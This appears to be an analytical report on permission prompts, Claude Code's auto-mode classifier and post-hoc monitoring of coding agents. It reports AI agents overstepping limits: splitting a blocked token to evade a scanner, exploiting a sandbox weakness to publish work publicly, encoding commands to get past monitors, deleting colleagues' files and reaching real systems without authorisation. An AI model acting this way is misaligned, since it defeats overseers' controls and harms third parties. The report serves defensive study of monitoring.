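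The game warned players about threats, and roughly 34% of the commands they saw were threats. That gave them good reason to set a low threshold for blocking, which led to false alarms. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game's author points out that real threats are far rarer, so players' vigilance probably wouldn't last through a normal working week.

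Even alert players struggled when a command's name hid what it did. They approved `npm run analyze` 65% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script's contents were visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action approved 40% of the overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the actions the task required. Their decisions varied a lot with the action: 88% let the agent phone the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

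Some of those approvals may have been sensible. A traveller might be glad of a phone call they hadn't thought to request. Yan counts the call as overreach because it fell outside the task, which is a stricter test than whether it did harm.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. An earlier post from the company put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but an approval rate can't show it. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused only harmful commands would approve 99.9% of prompts.

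Suppose two users each get 10,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful commands. One refuses 300 at random and will probably catch none of the ten. The other reads every prompt, catches nine, and refuses another 291 harmless commands because they prefer a different approach. Both have an approval rate of 97%, so distinguishing them requires a test with planted commands, like Anthropic's experiment.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they are willing to push back. But users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another design, and disappointing plans are probably far more common than dangerous commands. So the two rejection rates would differ even if users gave plans and permission requests their full attention.

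Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval designs and concludes that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the reviewer the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a typical example, `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show the user that risk.

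Putting more effort into checking an agent's work doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible failure. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

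Much of the skimming is selective, though. In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These users apply a second threshold of their own, which works when dangerous commands look dangerous but fails when they look routine, as `npm run analyze` can.

### Habituation or a reasonable response?

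In 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote about the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms make people respond more slowly or stop responding. One explanation is habituation, in which a response weakens through repetition whether or not the warning deserves attention. A different explanation is that people correctly learn that most alarms are false and spend their time on something more useful.

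Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments that help separate the two. Participants played chemical plant operators who did arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers. Different groups had alarms with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Everyone first practised with feedback, then saw the system's actual accuracy figures. The table shows what happened in the 10% groups.

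| Participants in the experiment | Could they check an alarm? | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | Acted on about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Checked most alarms |
| 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Still checked most alarms |
| 60 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms |

In the first experiment, ignoring the alarms was the right choice because nine in ten were false, and participants lost as many points for acting on a false alarm as for ignoring a true one. Once participants could check whether an alarm was true, they took alarms seriously again, even though the precision was just as low. Fatigue alone therefore does not explain why they had ignored the alarms, since a button for checking them would not have relieved it.

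Of the 35 people in the first experiment whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 behaved less rationally, answering some alarms and ignoring others. They couldn't tell which alarms were true, so mixing their responses gained them nothing over the better of answering every alarm or answering none.

A programmer is closest to the last group in the table. They can usually find out what a command does, but they have other work to finish. On this evidence, making commands quicker to understand may help less than asking for permission when the user isn't in the middle of something else.

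These experiments lasted about an hour at most, which may be too short for habituation to develop. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app wanted. Users heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Some of the decline must have been habituation, because a new appearance doesn't make a warning any more likely to be right, and a purely rational user would not have responded to it.

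*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed over a million reminders that software showed to 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But the study found no decline in acceptance of six newly introduced reminders over the following months. Volume and repetition seemed to matter more than how long a reminder had been in use, although patients who trigger many reminders also tend to be sicker, which could give clinicians good reasons to put some reminders off.

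The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits either explanation. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the look of the prompts for some testers and telling others roughly how many dangerous commands to expect. If varying the look helped more, the problem would be mainly habituation.

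Yan's study found no sign that higher precision helped, although it should in both cases. In a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and sent the other ten to the user. Overreach made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for the first group, who were prompted for every action. The second group still let 46% of the overreach through, slightly more than the first. The session may have been too short for users to notice that more of the prompts were warranted, but an operator shouldn't assume that users will become careful as soon as the false alarms stop.

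### When false alarms do more damage than misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. A second group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. A third group's alarm was always right, and a fourth group had no alarm.

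| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0.42 seconds |
| None | 0.82 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds |

Students who got false alarms would have responded faster with no alarm. They seem to have double-checked the gauge each time the alarm sounded. They also followed the target less well than students with no alarm, even while the alarm was silent. The groups had only about eight people each. A slow answer also matters less in manual mode, because the agent waits for it. Still, 56% of that group's alarms were correct, and the percentage is likely to be far lower for permission prompts.

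The effect doesn't always occur. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied with collision warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. When the effect does occur, it changes the cost rule, which counts a false alarm only as a fixed cost, C. Each false alarm also reduces B, because the user becomes less likely to act on the next true alarm.

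Asking about every command gives good protection only if the user keeps reading the prompts, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose users catch 17% of dangerous commands when prompts are rare and 5% when they are constant, and that the number of prompts causes the difference. A monitor that asked rarely enough to keep users at 17% could let 70% of dangerous commands pass without a prompt and still stop as many as manual mode does late in a session.

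### Allow-rules and bypassed checks

Claude Code's users can loosen the permission check themselves, and many do, whereas only the retailer can turn off a checkout scale that annoys shoppers. One Claude Code user told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Users usually loosen permission prompts with an allow-rule, which lets commands that match a pattern run without a prompt. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule might allow only a tool that formats code. But 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If the 5% and 43% are also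 shares of all active command-line users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that could let a dangerous command through.

Many users probably don't intend to grant that much. Someone tired of approving the same Python test may write a rule for Python in general because it is the quickest way to stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used AI agents said they had clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt. The paper tests a system that limits each such grant to a specific boundary, so users who click out of impatience grant less access.

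A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts entirely. If harmful commands are equally common in all sessions, and users catch 13.6% of them in the other three-quarters, the prompts stop about 10% of harmful commands overall. The allow-rules would lower that further. Bypassing prompts is reasonable in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage. Some of the bypassed sessions may run in one, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

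Even outside a sandbox, turning permission prompts off can make more sense than skimming them. Suppose a programmer's time costs €60 an hour and one command in 1,000 is harmful. Glancing at a prompt takes five seconds, costs about €0.08 and catches 13.6% of harmful commands. Reading it properly takes 30 seconds, costs €0.50 and catches 90%. Compared with no check, glancing saves money only if a harmful command would do more than about €610 of damage on average, while careful reading saves money above about €560. Skimming is therefore never the best option in this example, because turning the prompts off is cheaper below about €560 and careful reading is cheaper above it.

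That conclusion depends heavily on how well careful reading works. If it caught only 60%, which is closer to the results in Yan's study and the browser game, skimming would be the best choice for average damage between about €610 and €900. A single average is also a crude guide when most mistakes waste a few minutes but a few could destroy a company's data. A month of harmless prompts is weak grounds for bypassing all of them, because it teaches the user almost nothing about the rare mistakes, even though it teaches a lot about the common ones.

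*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that the approval process contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompts told the user too little, with some reports counted in both groups. We can't calculate how much riskier it is to bypass the prompts from these counts without knowing how many sessions with and without prompts ended safely.

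Salerno and colleagues warn developers of coding agents not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from its users' clicks could turn a hundred unread approvals into a standing permission.

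## Claude Code's automatic check on agent actions

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a second language model, called the classifier, that decides whether each action may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it in March 2026 as a research preview. On 14 August the company began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers who hadn't chosen another setting, and has since extended the default to every plan.

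### How an action gets approved or refused

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow a command, block it or require the user's approval. It ignores rules that would allow any program to run, such as the blanket Python rules that many users had written. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect the edits later through version control.

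Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, first answers yes or no without reasoning. Actions it clears run, but if it flags one, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions never need this slower stage, which keeps the cost down.

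The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It withholds the output because it can contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Without the output, the classifier can't check facts the agent has looked up. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or invented it.

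When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. This gives the agent a chance to correct the problem before anyone else gets involved. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is available to ask in an unattended run, the March version ended the run, whereas Anthropic's current documentation describes a version that refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

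### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One set contained 52 overeager actions from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
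| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It can't catch actions the filter has already let through, so it can increase the number of misses but not reduce it.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The range for the false-alarm rate is much narrower, roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

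The 52 actions have other weaknesses. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or where someone flagged it afterwards, so harm that nobody noticed is missing. The company also used them to tune the fast filter and to decide what the classifier should read. A fresh set might well produce more misses.

### What those rates mean in use

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in a session. If 100 harmless actions go to the classifier and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

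1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 = 33%.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a refusal. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". That may be right, but false alarms alone would produce a refusal in 10% of sessions if each session sent about 26 harmless actions to the classifier. To know which explanation is right, Gusto would have to look at the actions the classifier refused.

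False alarms are probably not independent. If they were, at a rate of 0.4% per action, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million groups of three actions. Three consecutive refusals therefore almost certainly share a cause. The agent may be persisting with something harmful, or the classifier may lack a fact, such as that a server belongs to the user's employer. According to Anthropic's documentation, missing context is the usual reason. A person can help in either case, so it is sensible to ask one after three refusals in a row. If false alarms cluster, fewer than a third of 100-action sessions would have one, but the affected sessions would have several.

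Precision depends on the base rate, which Anthropic hasn't published. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, precision is

(0.001 × 0.83) / (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.004) = 17%.

About five in six refusals would then be false alarms. The miss rate is uncertain, but raising it from 9% to 30% only lowers precision from 19% to 15%. The base rate has a much larger effect. Precision is 68% if one action in 100 is harmful and 2% if one in 10,000 is.

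At 17% precision, refusing is still worthwhile if stopping a harmful action does at least five times as much good as a false alarm does harm. This condition is easy to meet when a false alarm makes the agent retry once. A permission prompt with the same precision would be more disruptive because each false alarm would interrupt a person.

### Whether the reasoning stage is worth having

The next table applies the March rates to a million actions that reach the classifier, 1,000 of them harmful.

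| | Fast filter alone | Both stages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 84,915 | 3,996 | 80,919 fewer |
| Misses | 66 | 170 | 104 more |

Dividing 80,919 by 104 gives about 780, so adding the reasoning stage is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. This ignores the cost of running the extra stage, which would lower the figure slightly.

If a false alarm wastes a minute of a programmer's time at €60 an hour, it costs €1, and the break-even cost of a miss is about €780. But if the agent retries successfully and the user never notices, a false alarm might cost €0.10 in computing and delay. The break-even then drops to €78, and deleting a colleague's unmerged work could easily cost more than that. Letting the agent retry therefore weakens the case for the reasoning stage, because the false alarms that stage prevents cost less.

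The break-even of 780 false alarms is a rough estimate because the additional misses amount to only about five of the 52 test actions. A plausible range for that share puts the break-even between about 390 and 1,900 false alarms. The break-even also rises to about 7,800 if only one action in 10,000 is harmful.

Using the fast filter alone would probably also make false alarms more disruptive. It would refuse one harmless action in 12, so an agent doing innocent work would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 actions, and Claude Code would start asking the user for permission again. Some users would then bypass the check. The fast filter alone catches 93.4% of harmful actions, compared with 83% for both stages together, so it would stop less harm overall if its extra refusals led more than about 11% of users to bypass it. That seems plausible, since a quarter of interactive sessions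 already started with permission prompts bypassed before auto mode became the default.

### Misread consent and the categories that stay blocked

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it sometimes treated a request such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

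According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a specific request from the user removes the block on most dangerous actions. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite that branch on the server, but a general request to tidy the repository doesn't.

A smaller group of actions stays blocked whatever the user says. The built-in rule covers data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These blocks will sometimes frustrate users who had a good reason and said so clearly, but they don't depend on the classifier correctly judging whether the user consented, which is the judgement it most often got wrong. The stricter rule makes sense for leaks because a company can't take back a password once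 it has leaked.

Other defaults have become looser. In March, the block list included pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. The current rules allow this, although the classifier still checks the content for things like secrets. Users can add a rule that prompts them before every push. The classifier also now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The March error rates were measured with the old rules and model, so anyone relying on them should look for a newer test.

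### Auto mode against manual review

The August 2026 experiment offers the most direct comparison with people. Testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Using both checks would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed. An operator who adds a tired reviewer after the classifier shouldn't expect the two catch rates to combine as if their errors were independent.

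Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. The experiment also tested only clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate alongside the 89%, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from customers who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones.

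These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and serious harm occurred in 63 of them, the true risk would be the same in both. But if the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the published rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems could flag more auto-mode sessions if a blocked attempt made a session look suspicious even though no harm followed. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions flagged in either mode.

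Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for that kind of work. Manual sessions may therefore have included more work where serious damage was possible. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested. If people use auto mode for longer tasks, though, each session gives the agent more chances to do harm, and a comparison per action would favour auto mode more strongly.

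The real-session figures are encouraging, but they can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic could have run a better test when it changed the default in August, by switching a random half of its users first and comparing serious harm across all sessions in both groups, whether or not the safety systems had flagged them.

### Tests against deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and gave Anthropic some of them to learn from. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Among the attacks Apollo withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic didn't report how the false alarm rate changed, so a lower threshold could account for part of the gain.

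In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average.

### An independent test with far worse results

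*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. The agent had to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files or branches. Each environment contained things the user was entitled to change and very similar things the agent was supposed to leave alone, and the requests were often vague about which were which.

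The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 harmful ones, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

Some of the misses came from actions that the classifier never reviewed. In this test, files inside the project folder recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, so editing a file could have the same effect as running a command. The agent made 93 such edits, 51 of them harmful, and auto mode allowed them all because it doesn't review edits within the project. The agent often used the editing tool because the usual command wasn't available; it wasn't trying to avoid the check. Anthropic reasons that users can review edits later, which works well for program code but less well for a file that controls a live system.

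A bigger problem than the unreviewed edits is that the classifier's refusals gave essentially no information about which actions were harmful. Of the 160 actions it did review, it blocked 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so changing the threshold would not make it better at telling them apart.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic took its cases from employees' ordinary work, while the independent test concentrated on situations where the right target was hard to identify. The test was also limited by its use of a language model to label the actions, although people disagreed with the model on only six of 50. It also counted each attempt at a blocked command as a separate action, which inflated the false-alarm rate. Still, the test gives reason for caution about vague requests such as "clean up old branches", Anthropic's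 own example of something auto mode should stop.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain much of the poor result in a newer study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave the same 128 requests to a later version of Claude Code and to two rivals, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 harmful actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 harmless ones. The two rivals missed larger shares of their own agents' harmful actions, 93% and 80%, so the difficulty isn't specific to Anthropic.

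Across the three products, 132 of 143 harmful actions broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose files. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own, but the agent deleted a colleague's.

Nobody had told the classifiers about the rule, but Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. By that standard, the classifier should have stopped an agent that had guessed whose files to delete. Applying the same instruction strictly would also block many harmless guesses, and the false-alarm rates in both studies were already high.

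Yang and colleagues then extended each request with a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the classifier judge the same actions again.

| Test of Claude Code | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, all 253 actions | 81% | 20% |
| April 2026, the 160 actions reviewed | 70% | 32% |
| November 2026, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| November 2026, same requests judged again | 67% | 42% |
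| November 2026, limits stated | 8% | 2% |

Both error rates fell sharply, as they do when a monitor gets better evidence. The difference between 54% and 67% shows how much the classifier's decisions vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 harmful actions under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When all three products repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a harmful action in 384 runs, so the classifier had nothing to catch. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. However, the added sentences came from the answer key and were always complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits in advance, and may not know that a colleague's files are in the same folder.

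Using a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier was much less effective than the miss rate alone suggested. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one, but Opus declined to answer every time the reasoning stage required a decision, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The same study tested Anthropic's decision to withhold command output from the classifier. With the original requests, adding the output didn't reduce misses overall; the miss rate went from 58% to 62% across ten versions of a common checking procedure. But once the limits were stated, adding the output cut misses from 9% to 2%, because the output showed who owned job abc123. Anthropic would have to weigh that gain against the risk that the output contains a prompt injection, which the study didn't test.

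Some commands, like `npm run analyze` in the browser game, run stored instructions that the command doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which usually deletes temporary files but in one of their two example projects deletes the source code and its entire history. Their alternative runs each command in a sandbox, has a second model review the changes, and restores the earlier state if that model rejects them. In a test built around such commands, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the check blocked 1% of otherwise identical harmless ones. The check can't preview the deletion of branches from a shared server this way, because restoring the sandbox wouldn't bring them back.

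## Review after the agent has acted

An operator can also let the agent act outside a sandbox and judge the command by its results. The software records what the agent did, and a model or a person reads the record afterwards. The user doesn't have to wait for the review, but if the agent has deleted a colleague's branches, the reviewer can only try to restore them.

Anthropic uses both live blocking and later review in its own testing. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over the transcripts of past tests.

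### Separate thresholds for blocking and review

Wrongly blocking an action stops honest work, while wrongly sending it for review costs only the reviewer's time. Let K be the cost of a review, L the loss from a harmful action, and r the share of that loss that a reviewer can still undo. If the reviewer always recognises harm, a review pays for itself when

p > K/(rL).

Suppose a review costs €2 and a harmful action costs €1,000. Wrongly blocking an unattended agent costs €20, because its work stops until morning. The table shows the cheapest response at each probability of harm.

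| Share of the loss that review can undo | Do nothing | Review later | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 15% | Above 15% |
| 50% | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 3.5% | Above 3.5% |
| 10% | Below 2% | Never | Above 2% |

Without later review, the blocking threshold would be about 2% in every row. An operator with good backups and quick reviewers can therefore interrupt its agents much less often. If the agent sends emails or publishes files, r is probably low and later review is a poor substitute for blocking.

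The value of r also falls with time. Replacing a leaked password, for example, helps only if the company does it before somebody uses the old one. If the chance of preventing damage halves every hour, a review after 30 minutes can prevent about 71% of the loss. A review after four hours can prevent about 6%, and after a day almost nothing.

The delay gives reviewers better evidence. A reviewer can tell little from the command `npm run analyze` before it runs, but the record afterwards can show that data went to an outside server. A reviewer can also see patterns across several actions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that tried to use a login token to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. When a scanner blocked the token, the model split it into two disguised fragments and rejoined them at run time. OpenAI concluded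 that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

### OpenAI's 30-minute reviews

In March 2026, an OpenAI researcher described on a public forum how the company monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It read everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning, whereas Claude Code's classifier is not given the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. OpenAI sent higher-severity cases to a person within 30 minutes.

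The monitor had found agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some had tried to prompt-inject their users. OpenAI had not detected any real cases of sabotage or scheming.

The researcher gave no false-alarm rate, miss rate or precision. The 99.9% measures coverage, so a monitor that read everything and flagged nothing would score just as well. The researcher also didn't say how many cases people had to review or how long they took once a case arrived. If alerts queue up, the total wait could be longer than half an hour.

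OpenAI said that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with behaviour they hadn't reported. This is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because employees report only what they notice. One forum reader asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that agents' reasoning currently tends to reveal such plans, and that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

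The 0.1% of traffic that was not covered could matter more than its size suggests, because it came mainly from bespoke or local setups. If harmful actions were 100 times as common there as elsewhere, that traffic would contain about 9% of the harm. There is no evidence that they were, but unusual setups could easily lack controls.

Other readers worried that a model might cover for another copy of itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for this and said that several monitors, including older models, read each run. The researcher gave no figures on how often the monitors miss the same things.

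### Reviewing a task before it ends

On a long task, reviewing the agent's early actions soon enough can prevent later ones. Mowshowitz quotes another case from OpenAI, which told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed a benchmark's instructions to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then uploaded its work. A reviewer who saw the first attempts within 30 minutes could have ended the run before anything became public. Six later record-setting entries to the benchmark used the submission, so deleting it afterwards would have had little effect.

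OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with a monitor that can pause a session and notify the user. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low-severity. Because the replay used only tasks with known misbehavior, it can't measure how often the monitor pauses legitimate work.

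Mowshowitz objects that the model still wants to get around its restrictions and will learn what the monitor flags if it can keep trying. He would lock out a model that persists. Ending the session helps even if the model learns nothing. If a monitor misses one attempt in ten and each attempt is independent, an agent with 20 tries has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the first flag ends the session, that chance falls to 10%. Ending every flagged session also makes each false alarm more disruptive, so this rule suits attempts to break out of a sandbox better than ambiguous requests to tidy files.

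### Using unhappy users to find mistakes

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has also used people's reactions to choose which ChatGPT conversations to examine. Models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong to cause it. The conversations come from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

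Selecting conversations in which sentiment worsens makes each review more productive. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reading 1,000 of the worsening conversations would find about 20 violations, while reading 1,000 at random would find about 11. But even a perfect review of every worsening conversation would find only 18% of all violations, because the rest occur in the other 90% of conversations.

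The method can also find failures that nobody thought to test for. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained that all their data had gone. A monitor reading the request beforehand would not have had that evidence, but the complaint came too late to save the data.

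Harm to people other than the user is much easier to overlook. ChatGPT helped one user write a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges found the conversation because the user sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". They might not have noticed a scammer who sounded cheerful. Similarly, a user whose agent deletes a colleague's files may be pleased with the result.

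Users also get annoyed when a model has behaved correctly, for example by refusing a dangerous request, so someone still has to decide whether worsening sentiment means anything went wrong. Sheahan found that more capable models made better judges. However, the test set contained a larger share of problematic behaviour than real traffic does, so precision would be lower in ordinary use. OpenAI would need to examine randomly chosen conversations to learn what the method misses, just as shops rescan random baskets in full.

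The same signal could help estimate C, the cost of a false alarm. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT asked for permission to continue in eight consecutive turns until the user told it to stop. An operator could compare users' reactions after correct and mistaken interruptions. When an agent works overnight with nobody watching, there is no reaction to measure.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

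Even a thorough review can miss harm if it starts with the wrong records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

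Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. An AI agent that helped search for the relevant records had missed a set from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. A stricter threshold would not have found this incident sooner, because the scan never examined its transcript.

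Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

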